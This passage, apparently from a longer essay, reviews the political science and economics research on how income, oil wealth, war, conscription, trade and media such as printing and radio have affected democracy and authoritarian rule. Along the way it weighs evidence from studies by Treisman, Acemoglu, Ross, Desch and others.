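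He also found that the income at which democracy becomes common rose. Before 1940, more than half of the countries with incomes over $3,500 per head were democratic, but after 1945 the threshold was about $5,500. He attributes this to both superpowers supporting friendly dictators during the Cold War.

Short studies might also miss an effect if democracy comes long after incomes rise, as it did in Francisco Franco's Spain. Income per head quadrupled between 1939, when he took power, and his death in 1975, but his government remained a brutal dictatorship. A few years later Spain had some of the highest democracy ratings in the world. In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2014) tested whether this was typical among countries that were not yet democracies. He found no effect of income from one year to the next, but over periods of 10 to 20 years the cumulative effect was between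 0.18 and 0.25, close to Boix's estimate.

Treisman thinks the delay occurs because the dictators who last longest are the most determined to prevent reform, while reformers tend either to democratize or to lose power early. Growth can also prolong a dictator's rule while making his system less likely to outlive him. Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income passed $6,000 in 1990 dollars. On a 21-point scale, their countries' democracy scores fell by an average of 0.7 during their rule and rose by 8.1 in the decade after they left. The average rise for all non-democracies was 1.1.

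That contrast is striking, but the 21 cases are not all independent. Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria changed together when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and the Allies defeated and occupied Hitler's Germany. Scores did not rise after the reigns of Idris of Libya or Faisal of Saudi Arabia.

*Economic Development and Democracy*, a later review by Treisman (2019), estimates that a dictatorship with an income of $10,000 is 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to introduce at least minimally competitive elections within twenty years. For liberal democracy the difference is only 23 points, and the margin of error just reaches zero. Wealth seems to bring elections more reliably than it brings independent courts and civil liberties. Treisman also doubts that colonial history explains much about the present. The death rate of early settlers, which Acemoglu and his co-authors have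 used to infer what institutions Europeans set up, accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in democracy among former colonies. Settlers died in large numbers in Panama and Indonesia, yet both countries have been democratic for decades.

An average effect near zero may also hide opposite effects in different countries. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (2012), Cervellati, Jung and colleagues let the effect differ between groups of countries. They found that higher income went with more democracy in countries that had never been colonies and with less democracy in former colonies. This fits the idea that institutions matter, but not the idea that income never matters.

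Researchers still disagree about whether higher income leads to democracy. *Income and the eventual rise of democracy* (Debowicz et al., 2025) contrasts the research that supports Lipset with studies in which a fall in income leads to democratization, because people have less to lose by protesting. Both findings can be true if decades of growth make democracy more likely and a bad year then triggers the dictator's fall. On balance, the evidence favours a real but slow effect of income. It does not establish whether education, factory work, a larger middle class or something else is responsible.

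### Does democracy make countries richer?

Democracy could also cause growth, as the competition claim requires. Most economists doubted this in the 1990s and 2000s. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) quotes the economist Robert Barro, who wrote in 1997 that "more political rights do not have an effect on growth", and a 2005 review by John Gerring and co-authors, which concluded that the effect was negative or null.

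Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) reached a different answer in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, using data for 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. They estimate that democratizing makes a country's GDP per head about 20% higher in the long run than it would otherwise have been. Over three decades, that is about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is easy to miss when a country's growth can vary by several points from year to year.

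Their main difficulty was that dictatorships often fall during a recession. Suppose income per head drops from $1,000 to $950, the dictator loses power, and income returns to $1,000 within three years. Anyone who compared the later $1,000 with the $950 of the dictatorship's last year would credit democracy with a gain of about 5%, although the economy might have recovered anyway.

The economists dealt with the dip in GDP before democratization in three ways, two of which use each country's GDP in the previous four years. The first predicts what would have happened next and attributes only the remaining difference to democracy. The second, which they describe in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, estimates how likely each country was to democratize. It then gives more weight to countries that had a similar dip but remained dictatorships, so that it compares democratization with "almost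 democratization".

Neither method rules out a cause that GDP does not reflect, such as an able group of reformers. The third approach therefore used regional waves of democratization, such as the one in 1989, when events in neighbouring countries helped to bring down dictators regardless of how their own economies were doing. This approach has a weakness too, because neighbours also share trade, aid and recessions. All three approaches gave similar results. Democratization was followed by more investment and schooling, and by better health. Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies are also more willing to abolish the favours that dictators grant to their cronies.

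Later work has moved the estimate in both directions. *Mastering Panel Metrics* (Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2019) found a larger effect after correcting a bias that arises when a model estimates a separate baseline for every country. The most serious challenge comes from *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (Eberhardt, 2022). Earlier studies had assumed that democracy has the same effect everywhere. When Eberhardt let the effect differ by country, the average gain fell to about 10%. He had also found that the original result depended heavily on the choice of countries and years. In VoxEU's *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, he reports that the method using regional waves gives an estimate of almost 180% when limited to countries with complete data, six times the figure for the full sample.

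GDP figures may be biased. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official figures with satellite measurements of countries' lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by as much as 35%. If so, official data understate what countries gain from democracy. Boix, however, found that past democracy did not help to predict income in his data going back to 1820.

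Democracy probably increases income somewhat, but the 20% estimate is very uncertain. The older belief that poor countries must choose between elections and growth now has little support.

### Oil and rulers who need no workers

Writers on AI often cite oil because it can make a government rich without much work from its citizens. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that is funded by oil or other resource income and so depends little on taxing its people's work. According to the bargaining claim, such states should be slow to concede political rights.

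The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for their income. He suggested that this was partly because rulers can use oil revenue to keep taxes low and hand out benefits, or to pay for larger security forces. He also suggested that oil can make a country rich without the changes in schooling and employment that modernization theorists thought important for democracy.

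In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that Ross had compared different countries. A country with a weak government and little industry might depend on oil for the same reasons that it lacks democracy. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil, and found that growing resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Acemoglu and his colleagues had made the same kind of criticism of Lipset.

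Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil had changed. For much of the twentieth century, foreign companies controlled the oil in many countries and kept a large part of the profits. Governments took over most of this oil in the 1970s, just as prices soared. Reanalysing Haber and Menaldo's data to allow for this change, Andersen and Ross found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since the 1970s, but not before.

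Their reply is persuasive because a ruler cannot depend on oil money that goes to someone else. The timing also matches Treisman's finding that from 1973 the correlation between income and democracy became erratic and in some years vanished. When he left out countries that produced more than $2,000 worth of oil or gas per head a year, the correlation stayed between 0.40 and 0.68. But many of the largest exporters are in the Middle East, where neighbouring monarchies share much of their history and rely on foreign military protection. Treisman also notes that oil has never prevented democracy in Latin America.

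Oil states are also an imperfect test of the bargaining claim. Treisman points out that oil raises the exchange rate, which makes other exports more expensive and holds back industries such as textiles, where women in many countries first found paid work. People in major oil-producing countries also have less schooling than is typical at their income level. He concludes that the Gulf states became rich without modernizing. So the lack of democracy there could result from these social differences as well as from rulers not depending on taxpayers.

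Gulf rulers still need workers. In Qatar nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work, and the government can deport them. Under Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion, we would expect such workers to gain little from being needed. The citizens have high incomes and long lives but little say in government, so the welfare claim holds for them, though the bargaining claim does little to explain why.

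Oil or diamond wealth need not destroy an existing democracy. Norway had a constitution from 1814, parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, long before it found its first large oilfield in 1969. Botswana held its first national election in 1965, a year before independence and two years before prospectors found its first major diamond deposit. Diamond revenue then paid for roads, schools and clinics, and the country kept holding elections. The ruling party lost power in 2024, after 58 years, and handed over peacefully.

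Kuwait, by contrast, was already exporting oil when it adopted a constitution in 1962. Its elected parliament has had real powers, but the emirs have suspended it more than once, most recently in 2024. Long experience with elections does not always protect democracy in an oil state either. Venezuelans had elected their governments for four decades when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and he used oil revenue to build support while he weakened the courts and other limits on his power.

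Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay substantial taxes, so their government still depends on them. Norway therefore doesn't show that people keep their rights when the state no longer needs them, although it is sometimes cited as proof of this. Norway and Botswana are evidence that established institutions can control a new source of income, but they are weaker evidence that those institutions could survive if citizens' work became worthless.

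### China and Singapore

Singapore is the hardest case for modernization theory because it became rich without oil. Przeworski and Limongi recorded its 1990 income as $11,698, the highest they found under any dictatorship. In their statistical model, a country with that income had a 99% chance of being a democracy. According to Treisman, the only countries that have ever had incomes above about $25,000 in 2011 dollars are developed democracies, a few dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore.

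China's income per person was still below $15,000 in 2016, a level at which Treisman considers dictatorship quite common. It has grown by about 60% since then according to official figures, so it was probably still below $25,000 in 2025. China does not yet contradict the pattern as clearly as Singapore does, but it will if it keeps growing for much longer without liberalizing.

China is a more serious problem for the competition claim. In the 1990s and 2000s its income per head grew more than seven percentage points a year faster than America's, more than ten times the advantage that Acemoglu and his colleagues attribute to democracy. Even if Chinese officials exaggerated growth by a third, it would still have been exceptionally fast. The World Bank calculates that the number of people in extreme poverty in China fell by almost 800 million over four decades. Democracies can have an advantage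 on average while some autocracies do far better and others far worse. In Zaire, income per head fell by more than half under Mobutu Sese Seko.

Many economists used to argue that autocracies can copy technology but not invent it. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026) cites a study of 132 countries over 37 years in which autocracies innovated less, and two others that found no such link. China's record now makes the simple version of this claim hard to defend. In 2024 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranked China first in 57 of 64 important technologies, based on counts of highly cited research papers, up from three in the mid-2000s. Citations are an imperfect measure, since Chinese researchers often cite one another, but Chinese companies also dominate the world's production of batteries, solar panels and electric cars. The World Intellectual Property Organization's 2025 innovation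 ranking placed Singapore fifth and China tenth.

China and Singapore both grew by adopting some liberal institutions. China began its rapid growth after 1978, when its leaders let farmers sell crops for profit and allowed private and foreign companies to operate. Singapore has one of the world's freest economies, and foreign investors trust its courts to enforce contracts. On a ten-point index of economic freedom that Boix uses, democracies scored 6.09 and dictatorships 4.88 in 1975, but the former planned economies, including China, rose from about 4 in 1980 to 7 in the early 2000s. The success of China and Singapore is evidence that markets help countries grow and can do so without competitive elections.

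Other countries may find it hard to repeat the rapid growth that Singapore and China achieved under authoritarian governments. Singapore is a city of about six million people on one of the world's busiest shipping routes. China's income per head is still about a third of America's after allowing for lower prices, and its growth has slowed to around 5% a year. South Korea and Taiwan also grew quickly under dictatorships, but they became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s and are still among the world's leading makers of advanced computer chips.

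If Treisman is right about leaders, the main test of whether China's present income leads to democracy will come when Xi Jinping leaves office. Xi has been in charge since 2012, and the legislature removed the presidential term limit in 2018. Singapore changed prime ministers in 1990, 2004 and 2024. It was already rich each time, and the same party stayed in control. In the May 2025 election, that party won 87 of the 97 elected seats, five of them unopposed, and about 66% of the vote in the contested constituencies.

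## Wars, conquest and trade

Democracies and autocracies can compete economically for decades without either bringing down the other's government, but war can bring one down much faster. Defeat in 1918 ended the German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies, and in 1945 the Allies dismantled the governments of Germany and Japan and oversaw the creation of elected ones. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argued in *Aftershocks* (2017) that democracy spread in the twentieth century largely in waves that followed such sudden shifts of power. If he is right, the competition claim depends a good deal on who won the big wars and why.

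### Do democracies win?

Lake (1992), in *Powerful Pacifists*, found that democracies are more likely to win when they fight autocracies. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, calculated that democracies had won more than three-quarters of their wars since 1815. The pessimistic view of democracies at war is older, going back at least to Thucydides, who described how Athens lost to Sparta.

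Reiter and Stam give two main reasons why democracies tend to win wars. Elected leaders will probably lose office if they start a war and lose it, so they start only wars they expect to win, and a free press helps them judge their chances. Soldiers from societies that value the individual also show more initiative in battle. Reiter and Stam reject the explanations that democracies win because they are richer or because they come to one another's rescue.

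The first reason gives little support to the competition claim, because a democracy that wins by avoiding hard wars may still lose one that an autocracy forces on it. However, in their book's statistical model, democracies also have an advantage when another country attacks them, which careful choice of wars can't explain. This advantage is nearly as large as the one they have in wars they start.

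Desch (2002) counted the wars again in *Democracy and Victory*, using both Lake's method and Reiter and Stam's, and then removed those he considered unfair tests. These were wars in which one side was more than twice as strong on most measures, a non-democratic ally supplied most of the winning side's power, or one side had far more at stake. He also split the Second World War into three wars. Germany won the first in 1940, against democracies with slightly more steel, soldiers and people.

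| | Wars with a winner | Won by the democratic or more democratic side |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a clear democracy (Lake's method) | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| The same, fair tests only | 9 | 6 (67%) |
| Wars between a more and a less democratic side (Reiter and Stam's method) | 51 | 36 (71%) |
| The same, fair tests only | 21 | 12 (57%) |

If every war were a coin toss, democracies would win at least 23 of 28 about once in 2,000 tries, but at least six of nine one time in four. The fair tests therefore don't show that democracies have an advantage, but nine wars are too few to rule one out. Even if democracies won 80% of the time, they would win eight or more out of nine in fewer than half of all tries. When Desch reran a simple version of Reiter and Stam's statistics on his fair cases, the estimated effect of democracy hardly changed. It stopped being statistically significant because cutting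 the number of observations from 197 to 34 more than doubled the margin of error.

Desch's other objections are stronger. Britain, Israel and the United States account for three-quarters of the victories by the most democratic states, so the pattern may reflect something about those three countries. Britain has won 81% of its wars since 1648, though it was not a democracy for most of that time. It was rich, and the sea protected it. France, which has long land borders, won 58%. Strongly authoritarian states have also won many wars. On a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), the average winner in Reiter and Stam's data scores −1.41. States in the middle of the scale tend to lose, possibly because their governments are new or unstable.

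Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, found that democracies' advantage in war is no longer significant when draws count as a possible result. One of those draws was Vietnam, where Lyndon Johnson's officials knew that escalation would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate. Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme. This contradicts the theory's prediction that domestic politics should keep elected leaders out of such wars.

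In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter (2010) defends the usual practice of judging a war by which side achieved its military aims. Judging by long-term benefits would turn some democratic victories into draws, but it would also turn Germany's conquests of 1940 into defeats. The result would also depend on the date of the assessment. Reiter suggested that the invasion of Iraq might look worthwhile by 2014 if the country had become stable and reasonably democratic, but the Islamic State captured Mosul in June of that year.

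Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits the theory better. Stam wrote that year in *Why democracies win more wars than autocracies* that dictators tend to start risky wars. Russian commanders expected Kyiv to fall within days, but their troops retreated from the area within six weeks. Still, a dictator's bad judgement helps his opponents only if they are strong enough to exploit it.

### The size of the United States

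Most of the wars in these datasets changed the world's balance of power little, but the two world wars changed it substantially. Azar Gat, an Israeli historian of war, thinks the liberal side won both largely through luck. In "The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers" (2007), he pointed out that Germany and Japan were capitalist countries with modern industry and effective armies. In his view, they lost because they were medium-sized countries with few raw materials, while the United States was the size of a continent. He thinks the liberal democracies would probably have lost without the United States. The Soviet Union was large enough to compete but had an inefficient economy, so Gat does not think its collapse shows how a large capitalist autocracy, such as China, would fare.

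The economic figures support him. In Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998), American output in 1938 was about 2.3 times Germany's, but output per head was only about 1.2 times Germany's. Most of the gap came from America's population, which was nearly twice as large. The United States alone produced more than Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan together. Desch calculates that the Allies had almost four times as much iron and steel as the Axis in the European war, and thirteen times as much as Japan in the Pacific.

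The victory of 1945 was also only partly a liberal one. About 85% of the German army was on the eastern front for most of the war, so the Soviet Union, a dictatorship, did most of the fighting against Germany. It then imposed communist governments on Poland, Hungary and their neighbours.

America's size wasn't entirely an accident, though. The country had about five million people in 1800, and its wages and freedoms attracted many of the tens of millions who came later. It also gained territory by conquering Mexicans and Native Americans, which owed nothing to liberal institutions. The side the United States fought on wasn't an accident either. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss propose in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* that democracies win because they fight in larger and stronger coalitions, perhaps because they can agree more easily on how to share the gains. German leaders also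 helped bring America into the world wars, with submarine attacks in 1917 and a declaration of war in 1941.

On balance, Gat is right that size mattered more than efficiency, and that a different distribution of people and territory could have changed the course of the century. China now has about four times as many people as the United States.

### Railways and mass armies

War might also have helped free institutions inside countries by making rulers need soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below cover only years when a power was at war.

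| Century | Average size of army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues found no general increase in the size of armies after 1789, although many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution, when the government declared that every citizen could be called on to defend the nation. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but someone had to cart their ammunition, and they mostly ate what they found on the way, so an army of a million would have starved. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would otherwise have run out of food.

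Railways could carry food, shells and men to the front continuously. France first used them in war on a large scale in 1859, in Italy. After that year, the great powers' wartime armies were on average two million men larger, and the share of the population under arms was two percentage points higher. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more soldiers, depending on what else the model included. Countries that wanted big armies might have built more railways, but work by Dan Bogart shows that governments worried about war tended to take over railways rather than lay more track.

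After 1970 the share under arms fell back by two points. Missiles, satellites and laser guidance allowed armies to hit distant targets accurately, so massed infantry became less useful and easier to destroy. In the late 1970s Soviet planners feared that such weapons would defeat their plan to send a huge army west across Europe. This half of the argument is less secure, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and nuclear weapons arrived in the same period. The world wars also account for much of the earlier rise, and the railway results are weaker when those wars are excluded.

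### Soldiers, guns and the vote

Great powers therefore needed millions of soldiers for little more than a century, and many countries extended the vote in the same period. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, whose work von Knebel summarises, argue that the commitment problem connects the two, because conscripts who have the vote can hold a government to its wartime promises. This would help explain why, as Therborn observed, many countries became democratic just after a war.

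Britain's reform of 1918 fits this logic closely. Before the war, about two men in five could not vote, including many who later fought in the trenches. The new law gave the vote to men at 21 and to servicemen at 19, and took it away from conscientious objectors for five years. Women could vote at 30 if they met a property test. Most of the women who had worked in munitions factories were too young to qualify.

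Elsewhere the vote came long after conscription, if it came at all. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription to 1813 in Prussia, 1873 in Japan and 1874 in Russia. Until 1918, Prussia weighted votes by how much tax people paid. Japan took half a century after conscription to give all men the vote, and Russia took three decades just to get a national parliament. Around a million black Americans served in the Second World War, but Southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting until the 1960s. New Zealand had no mass army when it became the first country to let all adults vote.

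Rulers have other ways to make people willing to fight. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that governments that depended on conscripts provided more public services, took less for themselves and taught people to feel part of a nation. Those policies can improve welfare without giving anyone political power. The mass wars of the twentieth century also coincided with steeper taxes on the rich and a sharp drop in their share of income.

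Democracy may also lead to larger armies. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their people in the military than comparable autocracies, which may mean that citizens with rights are more willing to serve. Mass armies can't be necessary for democracy, because the number of democracies more than doubled in the decades after 1975, when armies were already shrinking. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and France suspended its own around 2001, and nobody lost the vote as a result, although both governments still needed those citizens as workers and taxpayers. War seems to have brought the vote sooner in countries where people were already demanding it, but conscription alone was not enough.

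The evidence that armed citizens make democracy more likely is weaker still. Rifles became cheap and common, as Orwell observed, but von Knebel reports little correlation between a heavily armed population and democracy. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet rebels needed NATO's air force to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. The Small Arms Survey estimates that in 2017 Yemen had about 53 civilian guns per 100 people and Japan had fewer than one. Supporters of the theory reply that armed citizens do not have to win, only to make repression difficult enough to deter a ruler, and that counting battles would miss the cases where deterrence worked.

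Unarmed protest has a better record than armed revolt. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53% of the mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. People may take up arms mostly against the harshest rulers, which would exaggerate the difference. But large peaceful crowds can persuade soldiers to change sides, which soldiers are less likely to do when they are being shot at.

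### Angell's argument

If industry made conquest unprofitable, liberal societies would not need to win so many wars. Norman Angell, a British journalist, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that this had already happened. Wealth had once consisted of land, gold and crops, which a conqueror could take, but by 1910, he argued, it depended on credit and contracts that crossed borders. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks and the German firms that borrowed from them. If Germany instead annexed a territory and respected its property, as it had in Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, the same people would still own the factories and farms, and the ordinary German would gain nothing.

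He supported this with bond prices. Belgium's 3% government bonds sold for 96, while those of the more powerful Germany sold for 82. Investors evidently did not think a small army put Belgian wealth at risk, but Germany invaded Belgium four years later.

Angell thought that war was futile, and he wrote the book because he feared that governments believed otherwise. He did not claim that war was impossible. The First World War, which people often cite as proof that he was wrong, is stronger evidence against the claim that war will not happen than against his claim that conquest does not pay. Even the winners finished the war poorer and in debt.

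Governments sometimes fight wars that both sides expect to be costly. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) explains that many scholars now see war as a failure to bargain, since both sides could have saved the cost of fighting by agreeing on terms. Suppose two countries dispute a province worth $100 billion, each has an even chance of winning it by war, and fighting would cost each $20 billion. Each can expect to gain $30 billion from war, so both would prefer to split the province evenly. But if each wrongly believes its chance of winning is 75%, each will demand at least $55 billion, and no split can satisfy both. If war instead cost each country $30 billion, the same mistaken beliefs would lead each to demand only $45 billion, and they could agree on a split.

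By this reasoning, trade and destructive weapons should make war rarer because both sides would lose more by fighting, but they do little to solve the commitment problem. In 1914 German generals believed that Russia's new railways and larger army would make it too strong to fight by about 1917, and no Russian promise could have reassured them.

### What occupiers took

Angell's other claim, that conquest does not pay, was severely tested when Germany occupied France in 1940. France had to pay Germany 20 million marks a day for its own occupation. German officials set the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, well above the mark's real value, so France owed 400 million francs a day. The occupiers used the francs to buy French goods. In *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimated that these payments took about a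 fifth of French output in 1940 and more than half in 1943.

To find out whether this was exceptional, Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) compared Nazi rule in western Europe with the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, Japan's empire in Asia and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial society. Modern economies produce far more than people need to survive, and an occupier can use their tax offices, railways and police. Factory owners and officials mostly cooperated to protect their firms and jobs, and Germany needed only a few thousand of its own police in France.

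This weakens the hope that industry makes aggression pointless, because a dictator willing to use terror could add the output of richer and freer countries to his own. But Liberman measured what occupiers collected, and the war itself did far greater damage. Germany lost millions of people, its cities and a quarter of its pre-war territory. Gains can also shrink over time. The Soviet Union stripped East Germany of factories after 1945, but by the 1970s it was probably subsidising its allies with cheap oil.

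Angell's argument may fit today's economy better than it fit his own. Stephen Brooks argued in 1999 that companies now spread production across many countries, so a conqueror would capture only part of the process. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, but its factories rely on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, and on engineers who might leave. Oil wells and mines are much easier to run after a conquest, so countries whose wealth comes from them lack this protection.

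### Trade, finance and peace

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, tested a wider version of Angell's idea in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007). He studied whether pairs of countries had military disputes between 1950 and 1992. Researchers already knew that democracies hardly ever fight each other. When Gartzke accounted for economic development, open financial markets and shared interests, democracy no longer made a significant difference to whether countries had a dispute.

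Gartzke's explanation for the effect of finance draws on the bargaining theory. If a leader makes a threat that frightens investors and money leaves the country, he has accepted an economic loss that a bluffer would avoid. His opponent learns that he is serious, and they can settle without fighting. Economic development gives neighbours less reason to fight over land, but rich countries can also afford to send forces a long way, so Gartzke did not expect wealth to end every kind of conflict.

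If he is right, markets keep the peace and elections contribute little to it. Allan Dafoe re-examined the statistics in 2011 and, after correcting several problems, found that pairs of democracies were still less likely to fight. The effects of markets and democracy are hard to separate because most rich countries with open markets in those years were also democracies, and many were allies of the United States.

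Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, but the two countries were at war a year later. Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence on trade encourages peace while leaders expect trade to continue, but encourages war if they expect to be cut off. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States in 1941. When the US government cut off supplies that summer in response to Japan's expansion, Japanese leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor to stop the American fleet from interfering.

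### Has war declined?

No great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War, and many writers regard this as a lasting change. Bear Braumoeller disputed this view in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found that countries used force against each other more often during the Cold War than before it, and that the rate fell only afterwards. He found no downward trend in how deadly wars become once they start.

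A few enormous wars cause most war deaths. The two world wars account for roughly three-quarters of all battle deaths in wars between states since the 1820s, so a long quiet period may mean only that the next enormous war has not happened yet. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could distinguish it from luck. Nuclear weapons and trade are good reasons to expect fewer big wars, but there isn't yet enough data on war deaths to confirm that they work.

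The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. But these conflicts killed about 129,000 people in battle, compared with around half a million in 1950, when the world had less than a third as many people.

Conquest now rarely eliminates a whole state, as Fazal found, but it has not ended. Dan Altman showed in 2020 that states still seize limited territory and hope to avoid a wider war, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a return to the older kind of conquest, aimed at a whole state, and by the start of 2026 Russia held about a fifth of the country. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia spent about 7% of its output on its armed forces in 2024, and the fighting has wrecked many of the towns it captured. The invasion shows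 that states still attempt conquests that Angell would have called futile.

Governments have also become less committed to open trade. The average American tariff rose from about 2.5% at the start of 2025 to around 17% by the end of the year, the highest since the 1930s. In January 2026, Donald Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his plan to acquire Greenland, but dropped the threat within days. The Supreme Court struck down many of the 2025 tariffs in February, and the administration announced replacements under other laws. World trade remains large. Exports and imports together were worth more than half of world output in 2024, about twice the share in 1970. But in Copeland's theory, leaders act on the trade they expect to have in ten years, and they now have less reason to count on that trade.

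## Printing, radio and the internet

Governments can also fall because their own people turn against them. To do so, people need to know what the government has done and how many others object, and every medium since the printing press has made this easier to find out. But the same media also let rulers address everyone at once, so they could strengthen either side.

Printers, broadcasters and phone companies all start with large, rich towns, whose politics would differ from those of villages even without the new technology. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, such as places where a hill blocks a radio signal.

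### The first presses

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by about two-thirds. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) found that the populations of cities with a press by 1500 grew by about 20 percentage points more over the next century than those of similar cities without one. The two groups had grown at about the same rate in the century before.

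Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar used only the differences in printing predicted by a city's distance from Mainz. Distance mattered because the technique was a trade secret. Durable type required the right mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and nobody published full instructions until 1540. Nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned the craft from Gutenberg's circle, and cities farther from Mainz were less likely to have a press. With this method, the estimated effect rose to 78 percentage points, but it is very imprecise. By the rule of two standard errors, the true effect could be anything from nothing to more than a tripling of a city's size.

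Nearly all of the gain came from ports, where merchants had the most use for printed handbooks on arithmetic, exchange rates and bookkeeping. That result depends on 45 ports, only 16 of which had early presses.

Dittmar controlled for limits on princes' power when he estimated printing's effect on city growth, but he did not study whether printing made cities freer. City growth is also weak evidence that printing improved welfare, because early modern cities had more deaths than births and grew by attracting migrants.

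The Reformation is closer to politics, since it was a revolt against the most powerful institution in Europe. Martin Luther's publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Rubin (2012) also used distance from Mainz in *Printing and Protestants*, and estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The difference fell to 44 points by 1560 and 29 by 1600, probably because presses had reached more cities and politics had more influence on which cities stayed Protestant. Rubin's 2014 published version gives 29 points as the minimum effect in 1600.

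Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts that distance from Mainz determined who could get a press, because more than 120 cities in what are now twelve countries already had one by 1480. Most of her tests examine a similar method, which uses distance from Luther's town of Wittenberg to predict which places became Protestant. She replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places, and distance from 24 of them also seemed to predict Protestantism. One was Rome, the seat of the Pope, and living closer to it can hardly have made people Protestant. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, as in the studies Morgan Kelly re-examined, so distance from almost any point will correlate with religion.

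This criticism weakens Rubin's result more than Dittmar's. Dittmar also tested distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found that only distance from Mainz had a significant effect on growth. But Rubin was trying to explain Protestantism, which Zhao found to correlate with distance from almost anywhere.

Even if presses did spread the Reformation, they did not necessarily spread liberty. The Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers, and used presses to print papal decrees and the indulgences that Luther attacked. Some princes and city councils welcomed reformers to strengthen themselves against the Church, and most Protestant rulers then imposed the new faith on their subjects. In 1525 rebellious German peasants printed a list of demands, the Twelve Articles, which included an end to serfdom. About 25,000 copies circulated within two months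 and helped the peasants agree on what they wanted, but the lords' armies defeated them later that year and killed tens of thousands.

### German radio before and after 1933

German radio is a better test because its political content changed twice in a few years. From 1926, regulations banned politics from the air. In 1929 the Nazis and other nationalists forced a referendum against war reparations, and the government responded by broadcasting political news and speeches in its own favour. It kept the Nazis and Communists almost entirely off the air. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations.

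In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated signal strength in more than 900 districts from the power and position of each transmitter. They then compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception.

| Election | Political speakers on the radio | Nazi vote | Estimated effect of radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None during the campaign | 2.6% | None |
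| September 1930 | All major parties except Nazis and Communists | 18.3% | 4.1 points lower |
| July 1932 | Government 16 times, Nazis 3 times | 37.3% | Lower |
| November 1932 | Government 17 times, Nazis never | 33.1% | Lower |
| March 1933 | Nazis 28 times, their nationalist allies 12 times | 43.9% | 2.9 points higher |

Hitler had never spoken on the radio before he became chancellor. He spoke on it sixteen times in the five weeks before the March 1933 election, and radio, which had previously reduced the Nazi vote, began to increase it.

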